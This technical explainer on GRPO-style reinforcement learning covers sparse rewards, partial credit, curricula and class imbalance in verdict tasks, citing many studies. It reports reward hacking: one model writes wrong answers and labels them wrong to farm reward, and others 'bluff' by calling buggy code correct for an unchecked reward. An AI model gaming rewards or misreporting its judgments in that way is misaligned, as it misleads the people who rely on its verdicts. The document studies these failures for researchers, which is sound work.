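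Each such group makes the replies about length more likely. The probabilities of all replies must sum to one, so replies missing from the group tend to lose probability, including the correct ones about dates. Plyusov and colleagues show that the total probability of unsampled correct replies can fall even as the agent's overall success rate rises.

They looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only rarely. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

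| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

GRPO with groups of eight more than tripled the model's accuracy, but the model left more problems unsolved after 256 attempts than it had before training. F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − share of successes)^γ, where γ is usually 0.5. At that value, a group with seven successes in eight keeps 35% of its weight, and a group with one success keeps 94%. Less of each update therefore reinforces what the model already does well.

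Much of the improvement may come from smaller updates, since ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached a pass@256 of 69.2%. Crowding out within a prompt also doesn't fully explain the fall in pass@k, which occurred even in a maze task where the reward accepted only one route per maze, leaving no alternative successes to lose. In that task, progress on some mazes seems to have worsened performance on others.

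F-GRPO cannot help with a group of eight failures, because multiplying an advantage of zero by any weight leaves it at zero.

### The zero-reward barrier

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, October 2025) tested methods meant for sparse rewards on a simple search problem. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches running out from a centre, and must give the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of length ten.

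Dr. GRPO and three methods that add something to the basic recipe all learned a small version of the task, with three branches of length three, on which the model started at about 20% success. On the hard version, all four stayed at zero.

VinePPO improves credit assignment, which means working out which steps of an attempt led to its result. It has the model generate several continuations from just before and just after each step, and the step's advantage is the difference between the two success rates. When no continuation succeeds, every step gets an advantage of zero.

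The second method, Progress Rewards, adds a dense reward, which scores each step as well as the final answer. It estimates success rates with a different model, called a prover, which in this case could be one that sometimes solved the task. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that were correct about 65% and 85% of the time. At least half of the steps received a non-zero score, but the agent still failed and often repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the agent, which may not have known how to continue from steps that were useful to a prover.

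The third method encourages diverse attempts by rewarding the model when at least one of several succeeds. When failure is nearly certain, its formula puts very large weights on the failed attempts. These weights pushed the model away from those attempts so strongly that it also began repeating itself. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented the repetition, but success remained at zero.

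Adding easier examples worked without any change to the algorithm. When half of the training graphs had five branches of length five, Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs as well. A model trained only on these easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, so the skill transferred.

Some easy examples did not help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails with ten branches. With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Mixing all the versions worked, so developers do not have to know in advance which difficulty will transfer.

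These experiments used one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods. However, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) provides theoretical support for the result on a similar problem. It studies a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learns to follow a chain to its end. The training time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the training data contains enough short chains, but otherwise the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training.

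### When easier examples get in the way

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones that it initially solved about 30% of the time. The mixture helped at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Mixing in problems that it initially solved about 60% of the time did even more harm.

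They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of training to keep improving wherever the agent already earns rewards. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem stalled learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem only slowed it, compared with training on the hard problem alone.

Two differences between the studies may explain their conflicting results. The same procedure solves all the graphs, while one mathematics problem may require an idea that the others never use. Also, training on the hard mathematics problems alone eventually led to success on about 6% of them, so easier problems could disrupt that progress, whereas training on the hard graphs alone produced no progress to disrupt.

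Training on easy examples first and hard ones later reduces this competition. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on logic puzzles about two or three people, then on puzzles about four or five, reached an average accuracy of 44.8%. Its accuracy was 41.2% when it trained on the same puzzles in random order and 31.0% before training. The robot-control researchers also trained in stages, starting with the three suites on which the model succeeded 2% of the time and adding the long tasks later. They relied on transfer to raise the success rate on the long tasks before training on them.

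For the contradiction-spotting assistant, the easy examples could be requests whose conflicting requirements are next to each other, and later examples could put more text between them. But if all the easy conflicts involved numbers, the assistant might learn only to compare numbers, much as the model trained on two-branch graphs learned to check only two branches.

### Partial credit

Another way past the barrier is to score failures by how close they came. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about long conversations, using notes retrieved from them. Their single graphics processor could fit only four attempts per question. At first, an answer earned 1 if it matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, plus up to 0.2 for using the right format. The correctness reward stayed at 0.0 for several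 hundred steps. The format bonus could still vary, so the model could learn to format its answers but not to get them right.

The researchers then rewarded answers for the words they shared with the reference, measured by F1. By step 5 the average correctness reward was 0.23, with enough variation between answers for GRPO to use. Exact matching may have been part of the problem, because it rejects a full sentence that correctly names Spotify when the reference is "Spotify". The best training mix improved the final F1 score only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another.

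Partial credit had a much larger effect in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by Sun, Cao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in an invented language for sorting coloured tapes. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when a program had to pass every test to earn a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

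The researchers solved this by taking the model trained on partial credit and switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A developer who looked only at the success rate during those steps might well have stopped the run.

This is consistent with the failure of dense rewards on the graph task because the two kinds of reward have different sources. A test result is available for any program, even one that fails overall, but VinePPO's step scores depend on continuations that reach the right answer, so they are zero when the agent never reaches it.

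Partial credit can reinforce failure, as a classifier's graded scores can. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that the best of a group of wrong attempts gets a positive advantage. Suppose the developers gave the assistant half a point for expressing doubt about a request without naming the conflict. In a group without a full success, vague doubt would get the highest advantage, and the assistant might learn to doubt every request. Sun and colleagues returned to the strict reward once full successes appeared, which removes that incentive.

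### More attempts and better-chosen prompts

If the agent succeeds occasionally, developers can generate more attempts until one succeeds, as DAPO does by replacing groups of attempts that all received the same reward. The number of attempts needed rises roughly as 1/p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. DAPO also tends to fill the batch with easier prompts, because those produce groups with both successes and failures.

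Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, allocates the extra attempts more selectively. It starts with eight attempts per prompt. If all eight fail, it adds two at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. Eight more attempts give a prompt with a 2% success rate a 15% chance of at least one success, but a prompt with a 0.1% success rate only a 0.8% chance. AERO also discards many of the surplus failures before the update. With the same generation budget as GRPO, it used about 48% less computation in total and reached similar or slightly better accuracy. Most of the reduction came from updating on fewer attempts, about 4.6 per prompt instead of 16.

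A training method can also predict which prompts will be useful before generating anything. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) sorted mathematics problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. The method keeps a probability distribution for how much the rewards vary in each bin. At every step it draws a random value from each distribution and picks problems from the bin with the highest draw. The distributions for neglected bins widen over time, so the method eventually tries those bins again.

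Training Qwen3-1.7B this way raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% when problems were chosen at random. DAPO needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. Returning to neglected bins matters because hard prompts may become easier during training. Koyluoglu cites a search-agent run in which about 20% of queries went from zero-variance to mixed groups as training progressed.

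Choosing prompts well saves computation, but it does not directly help with prompts the agent always fails. The agent can improve on those only if practice on other prompts makes success possible.

### Learning from groups of failures

Developers can keep all-failure groups and change the advantage so that these groups contribute to training. Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of eight failures then pushes the policy away from all eight replies.

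On average, this push makes success more likely. The average of ∇ log π over failed replies is −∇p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate and ∇p is the direction that raises it fastest. An advantage of −1 reverses the sign, so the expected update points along ∇p. Nie and colleagues show that updates from all-failure groups therefore raise pass@G, the chance of at least one success in a group.

But ∇p equals p times the average gradient term of the successful replies, so the part of the update that makes success more likely shrinks towards zero as success becomes rarer. The part that makes the group's failures less likely does not shrink. Lowering the probability of eight wrong replies mostly raises the probability of other wrong replies.

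With groups of four on GSM8K, the fixed reference raised accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, averaged over seven runs, while a baseline that used the group mean reached 28.4%. With groups of eight, the baseline reached 81.7% and the fixed reference 85.8%. These results are what one would expect if zero-variance groups were the main obstacle.

Part of the 45-point gap may reflect learning to finish an answer in the required form, since the untrained model already scored 81.4% in a separate test on 200 questions that used sampled answers and allowed longer ones. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, with groups of eight, the fixed reference did worse than the baseline (29.3% against 32.3%). Qwen3.5-2B, the weakest model, did not improve. Nie and colleagues attribute this to its having almost no chance of success on most problems.

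Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep the group mean but give more weight to prompts with low success rates. One version divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group mean

When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 15 instead of 3.9, and each failure gets −1. If all 16 fail, each still gets −1.

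They trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles that it at first solved about 2.5% of the time. Accuracy reached about 80% with the heavier weights and 74% with GRPO. The methods performed similarly until they approached 74%, so the heavier weights seem to have helped with the hard problems that remained late in training, not with getting started. In two experiments that began at success rates of 30% and 40%, the choice of weights made no meaningful difference.

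Heavier weights also magnify lucky guesses, which SignBalance is designed to prevent. Heavier weights are a better choice when guessing rarely works, as in these puzzles, than when the agent picks from a short list of answers.

### When the success rate is exactly zero

If the agent has no chance of succeeding, more attempts won't help. A fixed reference won't help either, because ∇p is zero and the agent only moves at random between ways of failing. Qu and colleagues also tried to widen the search on hard problems by rewarding varied output and allowing larger updates towards unlikely words. Both methods made the model's output more random without making more of the problems solvable.

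To get past zero, the agent needs information that its own pass-or-fail results do not contain. Easier tasks and partial credit can provide it, as can showing the agent part of a solution. POPE adds the opening of a human-written solution to a hard problem and trains on a mixture of problems with and without this help. The agent writes the rest, so GRPO reinforces the agent's own text. After training, the agent solved more of the hard problems without help, and pass@8 was about 13% higher than in runs that mixed in easier problems.

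*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* gives such guidance only after a group of ordinary attempts has failed. It proves that guided attempts are more likely to produce a success than the same number of extra ordinary attempts if the guided success rate is higher than p. At p = 0, any hint that raises the success rate above zero is enough. If guidance raised it to 20%, eight guided attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success, while ordinary attempts would never produce one. For the assistant, the hint could be a sentence stating that two of the user's requirements conflict, without identifying them. The developers would then have to check that the assistant still finds conflicts without the hint.

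The agent can also learn from worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. A teacher wrote solutions to 20 of them, and the model trained on these solutions before ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, averaged over five models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The GRPO-only runs had no teacher, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the solutions from that of the choice of problems.

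| Remedy | What it needs | Can it help when p is exactly 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling mixed groups | About 1/p attempts per success | No |
| Adaptive attempts | A spare budget for failed prompts | No |
| Choosing prompts in advance | Estimates of how much rewards vary | Only through transfer from other prompts |
| Fixed reference | A success rate that is low but not negligible | No |
| Heavier weight on hard prompts | Occasional successes that are not mostly luck | No |
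| Curriculum | Easier tasks that require the same skill | Yes, if the skill transfers |
| Partial credit | A score that distinguishes better failures from worse ones | Yes |
| Hints or worked examples | A person or stronger model that can supply them | Yes |

Developers can rarely tell whether p is exactly zero. If 256 attempts at a prompt all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts would soon produce a success at that rate, but if the rate were one in a million, developers would in practice face the same problem as if it were zero.

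## When the agent's own task is to give the rare verdict

Suppose the developers change the task so that the agent reads a request and decides whether it contains a contradiction. The right answer is "yes" for 2% of requests. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reward contains no errors, because the developers know the right answer for every training request, and successes are plentiful.

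An agent that always answers "no" earns an average reward of 0.98. In the subtle case, d = 1, a judge that is right about 69% of each class earns only 0.69, so the correct reward is higher for the agent that has learned nothing about contradictions. Average reward here equals accuracy, so the policy that earns the most is the classifier that makes the fewest errors. At d = 1, that classifier almost never answers "yes" and earns about 0.000001 more than the agent that always answers "no".

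The reward also gives the agent little reason to read more carefully. This table shows the most that a judge can earn on average:

| Judge | 2% of requests contain a contradiction | Half of requests do |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| Best at d = 1 | 0.980 | 0.69 |
| Best at d = 2 | 0.982 | 0.84 |
| Best at d = 4 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

If the agent's reading improved from d = 1 to d = 2, it would give 15 more correct verdicts per 100 requests on the balanced mix, but only about one more per 500 on the natural mix.

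### Why comparing verdicts on one request does not help

GRPO compares replies to the same request, which identifies the better verdict for that request but does not remove an imbalance between requests. Suppose the agent answers "yes" once in every group of eight. If the request contains a contradiction, the "yes" gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "no" gets −0.38. If it does not, the signs are reversed. When 20 of 1,000 requests contain a contradiction, 20 groups push the agent towards "yes" and 980 push it equally hard towards "no".

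This would not matter if each push affected only its own request. But all the requests share the agent's parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out what follows from that. Let h be the probability that the agent answers "yes" to a request. If GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a group of n verdicts pushes the log-odds of "yes" by an expected amount proportional to

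(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for "yes" − average reward for "no")

In this task the last bracket is +1 for requests with a contradiction and −1 for the rest. A push on one request also moves the verdict on another, by an amount that depends on how closely their gradients align. Let s be the average alignment between requests from different classes, divided by the average alignment among requests with a contradiction. The agent then becomes more likely to spot contradictions only if

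sum of h(1 − h) over requests with a contradiction > s × sum of h(1 − h) over the rest

If h starts out the same everywhere, the sum on the right is 49 times the sum on the left, so s must be below about 0.02. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, s was 1.03 before reinforcement learning. A step moved the verdict on every item by almost the same amount, as if it were adjusting a single bias towards one answer. Their two classes were about equally common, so using a factor of 49 applies their formula to a case they did not test.

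The inequality can still hold later if the agent almost stops saying "yes" to ordinary requests but keeps saying it to some of those with a contradiction. When both probabilities are small and s is 1, the TPR must be more than 49 times the FPR. A classifier must meet the same condition before its positive calls improve its accuracy. An agent that cannot meet it drifts towards "no" until nearly all its groups are unanimous and give no signal, as in "When the reward is true but success is rare".

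### The incentive in a model that judges its own answers

Yang and colleagues trained language models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge the solutions, and they derive the incentive from the reward alone. At each step, the model writes several answers to a question, and a rule-based checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1. The model also writes several critiques of earlier answers, in a stage they call second-order rollout. Each critique ends in a verdict of "correct" or "wrong", and a right verdict receives a reward of 0.7.

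Let R be the share of judged answers that are correct, P₁ the chance that the model recognises a correct answer, and P₂ the chance that it recognises a wrong one. The average reward for a verdict is

0.7 × [R × P₁ + (1 − R) × P₂]

The derivation assumes that P₁ + P₂ stays constant between neighbouring training steps, so the model can improve on one class only by getting worse on the other. Because J = P₁ + P₂ − 1, this is the same as holding J fixed. If S is the constant sum, replacing P₂ with S − P₁ gives

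0.7 × [(2R − 1) × P₁ + (1 − R) × S]

If fewer than half of the answers are correct, 2R − 1 is negative, and the model gets more reward by recognising fewer correct answers. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, R rose from about 10% early in training to about 45% late in training. The incentive to say "wrong" therefore shrank to about an eighth of its early strength but never reversed.

Assuming a constant J is reasonable for a judge that treats both classes alike, because its cut-off is where J peaks, and a small shift in the cut-off hardly changes J. In the running example, 2R − 1 is −0.96, so each percentage point of accuracy that the agent trades from contradictions to ordinary requests raises its average reward by 0.96 percentage points. As the agent moves further towards always saying "no", J falls from 0.38 to 0, but the reward keeps rising.

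### Paying more for the rare verdict

One remedy is to set the reward at 0.35/R for recognising a correct answer and 0.35/(1 − R) for recognising a wrong one. The class shares then cancel, and the average reward becomes 0.35 × (P₁ + P₂), which does not favour either verdict. In the running example, with 0.5 in place of 0.35, the developers could give a reward of 25 for a right "yes" and 0.51 for a right "no". Always answering "no" would then average 0.5, while the judge that classifies 69% of each class correctly would average 0.69.

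If a correct "yes" earns a reward of A and a correct "no" earns B, the agent should answer "yes" when the probability of a contradiction exceeds B/(A + B). With rewards of 25 and 0.51, this threshold is 2%, the same threshold that stops a reward classifier from defaulting to the majority class.

Yang and colleagues also used the rewards to make the model stricter or more lenient. A reward of 0.6 for an accurate "correct" verdict and 0.8 for an accurate "wrong" verdict means the model should say "correct" only when it is at least 57% sure. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised the precision of its "correct" verdicts and lowered their recall. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

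Class-weighted rewards were in use before they were applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, Lin, Chen and Qi (2019) trained an agent to classify one example at a time. It gained points for a correct label and lost them for a wrong one, with 1 point at stake on rare-class examples and λ points on common-class examples. They tried values of λ from a twentieth to twenty times the ratio of rare to common examples, and the agent did best when λ equalled that ratio.

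One of their tests used film reviews, with 250 positive and 12,000 negative examples for training. They measured performance by the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 0 for a constant verdict:

| Method | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.03 |
| Adjusted threshold | 0.36 |
| Undersampling | 0.51 |
| Class weights in the loss | 0.56 |
| Class-weighted rewards | 0.68 |

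The weighted rewards may not explain the whole lead. The game also ended whenever the agent misclassified a rare example, which changed the mix of examples in its training memory.

Class weights can fail in GRPO because all eight verdicts on a request concern the same class. The weight multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A lone correct "yes" gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 25. Developers can preserve the weights by applying them to the advantages afterwards or by using Dr. GRPO, which skips the division and would give that "yes" an advantage of +0.875 for a reward of 1 and about +22 for a reward of 25. Yang and colleagues put answers and critiques in the same group before computing advantages, so their weights did not simply cancel.

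### Balancing the examples

Developers can instead show the agent equal numbers of each class. Yang and colleagues did this with a filter. For each question that the model answered both rightly and wrongly, they kept one correct and one wrong answer for judging. They compared the filter with random sampling in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Answers that the model judged in training | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of solutions |
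|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random sample, weighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| Filtered, half correct and half wrong | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The verdict test was also split evenly between correct and wrong answers, so giving the same verdict every time would have scored 50%. Random sampling lowered the model's accuracy but didn't make it collapse. The filter's small lead over weighting may have another cause, since the filter also removes questions that the model always or never answers correctly.

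A milder imbalance did cause a collapse in *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Mirror-Critique, trains a verifier model to critique a solution and end with "True" or "False". A small language model first wrote example critiques by comparing solutions with reference solutions, and the researchers kept those with the correct verdict. They trained the verifier on these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts.

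When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the verifier soon moved towards answering "False" every time, which gives an average reward of 0.75. Sampling correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers fixed this, and the verifier's reward and F1 score rose during training. The researchers used the trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to weight votes among 16 solutions to each problem. Accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 55.5% for the same verifier before reinforcement learning and 55.7% for a simple majority vote.

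The verifier collapsed with three wrong solutions for each correct one, while the second-order rollout model began with about nine and did not collapse, so the size of the imbalance does not explain the difference. The second-order rollout model was also learning to solve the problems, which raised the share of correct answers towards half and weakened the incentive to say "wrong". The verifier's data stayed skewed.

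Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, tested balancing on three tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether a hospital patient would be readmitted, whether a contract supports a statement, and whether a conference accepted a paper. The model first learned from a larger model's reasoning, then received +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class:

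| Task | Share of rarest class | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without balancing | Trained with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 22% | 0.620 | 0.586 | 0.652 |
| Contracts | 11% | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.851 |
| Paper acceptance | 37% | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.825 |

Without balancing, the model predicted readmission for 6% of patients, although the true rate was 22%, and it performed worse than before reinforcement learning. Balancing made almost no difference on the contracts, even though their rarest class was rarer than readmission. The model could already classify contracts well, while discharge notes gave it much weaker evidence about readmission. This fits the earlier finding that rarity harms learning most when the classes are also hard to tell apart, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

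A balanced batch can become unbalanced if one class produces more unanimous groups, because those groups drop out of the update. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues' method, BD-GRPO, draws extra examples from each class, discards the unanimous groups, and fills a fixed quota for each class from what remains. It reached its best performance three to five times as fast as a version that balanced the classes but kept the unanimous groups.

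Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, balanced verdicts without an answer key. Their model solves each problem many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The model then judges up to eight solutions that reach this answer, and writes the same number of verdicts on one solution that reaches the least common answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of wrong solutions that the model rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed at about 5%. Its J therefore rose from about 0.17 to about 0.45.

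When Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a comparison method that lacked this balance, the model came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. Because it then tried to revise the solutions it had rejected, its final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. The comparison method also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from imbalance.

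### Is balanced data enough?

*BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) argues that balanced sampling also needs a different reward. The method trains a model on a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, scales the reward by the model's confidence in its verdict, and adds an entropy bonus to keep the model from committing to one verdict too early. On eight tasks, including fact-checking and detecting harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B reached an average accuracy of 97.3% with the full method, 81.8% in a run the paper describes as equal sampling without the new objective, and 29.9% without the entropy bonus.

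These results show little about imbalance. Pandey and Jin report the 81.8% run under the heading "Removing equal data sampling", which contradicts their description of the run, so it is unclear what the comparison isolates. The run without the bonus scored 8% on film reviews, half of which are positive. A constant verdict would score about 50%, so that run did not simply settle on the common verdict. Pandey and Jin did not vary the class ratio. When they trained models on one set of harmful requests and tested them on another, accuracy was only 54% to 62%.

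Balancing can also fail if the agent influences which examples it will judge. Yang and colleagues rewarded one model only for its verdicts, while it also wrote the answers it judged. The model in effect created its own imbalance by writing wrong answers and labelling them all as wrong, which is much easier than solving problems and judging the solutions.

Using a fixed set of answers prevented this, as did also rewarding the model for correct answers. The same risk would arise if the contradiction-spotting agent wrote its own test requests, since it could choose to write only consistent ones and always answer "no".

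Even on balanced data, a guess earns the reward half the time, so training also reinforces correct verdicts that have wrong reasons. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model revise its answer after each critique. A critique earned extra reward if the revised answer was correct, and the bonus was larger if the critique had called the original answer wrong. This improved both solving and judging on the 500 mathematics problems. In the contradiction task, developers can check the reasons more directly by requiring every "yes" to name the two requirements that clash.

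### When only one verdict can be checked

If the agent names two requirements that clash, a person or program can check whether they do, but a "no" gives them no specific claim to check. Developers who have no labels for the training requests therefore have to reward "no" without verifying it. An agent that misses a contradiction, or finds one and ignores it, then gets the same reward as one that correctly reports that there is none.

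Bottman and Oblomkov studied this situation with Python functions, half of which contained a bug. The model could call a function correct and receive a fixed reward b without any check. Or it could call the function buggy and give an input that makes the function fail, for a reward of r if a test confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. They call it a bluff when the model says a buggy function is correct. If the model's failure examples work with probability p, the average reward for reporting a bug is p × r, so the model should keep reporting bugs honestly when pr/b is above 1.

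That comparison assumes the model knows which functions are buggy. If it cannot tell, and a share q of all functions are buggy, reporting a bug earns an average reward of only q × p × r. Honesty then earns more only when pr/b is above 1/q. With half of the functions buggy, this threshold is 2, close to the 1.9 to 2.0 that Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from their models' gradients. With contradictions in 2% of requests, it would be 50. The threshold falls towards 1 as the model learns to recognise correct functions, so a run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 1/q should first get worse and then recover.

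Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter coding model broadly followed this pattern:

| Training | Buggy functions reported | Correct functions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% |
| pr/b = 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| pr/b = 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| pr/b = 2 | 74% | 79% |
| pr/b = 3 | 93% | 45% |
| pr/b = 1.25, buggy functions only | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show the opposite failure, in which the model reports bugs in correct functions. This happens when the reward for bug reports is too high or the training data contain only buggy functions. Each row comes from a single run, but a second coding model behaved similarly at the ratios that Bottman and Oblomkov tested on both models.

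The success rate p can also change during training. In another experiment, a model decided whether a statement followed from a set of rules. A checker rewarded "does not follow" only when the model gave valid evidence, while "follows" could earn a reward without a proof. At pr/b = 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, the model at first gave the honest "does not follow" less and less often. But its evidence improved, raising p from 0.77 to about 0.86 and pr/b above 1. All four runs recovered, and the model gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the statements that did not follow. Four other runs rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better evidence did not increase the reward in these runs, and all four ended with the honest verdict on 1% or less of the statements that did not follow.

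Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest giving a large reward for checked reports at first and reducing it once p has risen. On harder puzzles, they first rewarded the model only for valid evidence, then set the reward for checked reports so that pr/b was 0.92, with p taken as the original model's success rate. Three such runs ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start.

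A collapsed model's activations may still contain information that is missing from its verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to predict the correct verdict from the model's internal activations. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same classifier still ranked two random statements, one from each class, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Most statements that did not follow had moved to the wrong side of its original cut-off, much as rare positives fall below the cut-off of a reward classifier that can still rank them.

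### What balancing costs when contradictions are rare in use

An agent that trains on a balanced mix learns to judge as if half of all requests contained a contradiction. If only 2% do when people use it, it will raise too many false alarms. Here is what would happen with 10,000 requests, 200 of which contain a contradiction:

| d | Contradictions found | False alarms | Total errors | Fewest possible errors |
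|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 3,024 | 3,086 | 200 |
| 2 | 168 | 1,555 | 1,587 | 181 |
| 4 | 195 | 223 | 228 | 45 |

At d = 1, the balanced judge makes 15 times as many errors as one that always outputs "no". It raises about 22 false alarms for each contradiction it finds, so it is worth using only if missing a contradiction does more harm than about 22 false alarms.

The balancing experiments do not measure this drawback. Yang and colleagues tested verdicts on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and Lin and colleagues did the same with film reviews. Zhou and colleagues kept the natural share of readmissions in their test set, but macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, so it does not show whether the total number of errors rose.

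Developers can reduce the false alarms by basing the rewards on the harm from each error instead of on the class ratio. Suppose a missed contradiction is ten times as bad as a false alarm. On the natural mix, the reward for a right "yes" should be ten times the reward for a right "no". Balancing the mix makes contradictions 49 times as common relative to other requests, so the reward for a right "yes" should then be only 10/49 of the reward for a right "no". Either way, the best judge at d = 1 would find about 28 of the 200 contradictions and raise about 180 false alarms. But these rewards again favour "no", by a factor of about five, and the verifier in *Critique to Verify* collapsed when the imbalance was only three to one.

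The safer order may be to train on balanced data with equal rewards and make the agent stricter afterwards. That requires a graded score, which a one-word verdict does not provide. *Critique to Verify* obtains one by running the verifier 16 times on each solution and counting the share of "True" verdicts. The developers could do the same and report a contradiction only if, say, at least 15 of 16 runs answer "yes". The share of votes is not a reliable probability, so they would have to choose the cut-off using held-out requests with the natural 2% base rate. About 5,000 such requests would give them 100 contradictions to test on. If all 16 runs always agree after training, no cut-off can separate the doubtful cases from the clear ones.

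## Choosing between a learned and a true reward

A true reward recognises the target behaviour whenever it appears, but if the agent rarely shows it, almost every attempt earns 0. A learned reward can give partial credit for a near miss, but a classifier trained on skewed labels may reject the behaviour developers want. Which one works better depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is and which mistakes the learned reward makes.

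### How long a rare behaviour takes to learn

In Rad and colleagues' equation, the success rate s grows at a speed of (J/σ) × [s(1 − s)]² multiplied by the step size. Integrating the equation gives the time an agent needs to go from a starting success rate s₀ to 50%. Time is measured in units of 1 divided by the step size, so smaller steps mean more updates per unit.

With a true reward, J is 1 and σ is √(s(1 − s)), which leads to

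time = 2(1 − 2s₀)/√(s₀(1 − s₀)) ≈ 2/√s₀

A behaviour that is 100 times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to learn.

False positives change this because they keep σ large. When successes are very rare, nearly all the replies that a classifier accepts are false positives, so σ stays close to √(FPR × (1 − FPR)) however rare the successes become. The time is then

time ≈ √(FPR × (1 − FPR)) / (J × s₀)

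and a behaviour that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long. The table compares a true reward with a good classifier that has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, so its J is 0.9.

| Starting success rate | Time with the true reward | Time with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 2% | 14 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 260 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 2,400 |

Below a success rate of 5%, this classifier accepts more failures than successes. At 0.01%, it accepts more than 500 failures for each success. By Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, noise multiplies training time by 1/J, which would lengthen training by only 11% here. That rule leaves out σ, so it badly underestimates the delay for rare behaviours.

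All these times assume very large groups. At a success rate of 0.01%, a group would need tens of thousands of replies to contain several successes. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65 however rare it is, so the time grows as 1/s₀ even with a true reward. These are the times for a starting success rate of 0.01%:

| Reward | TPR | FPR | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
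|---|---|---|---|---|
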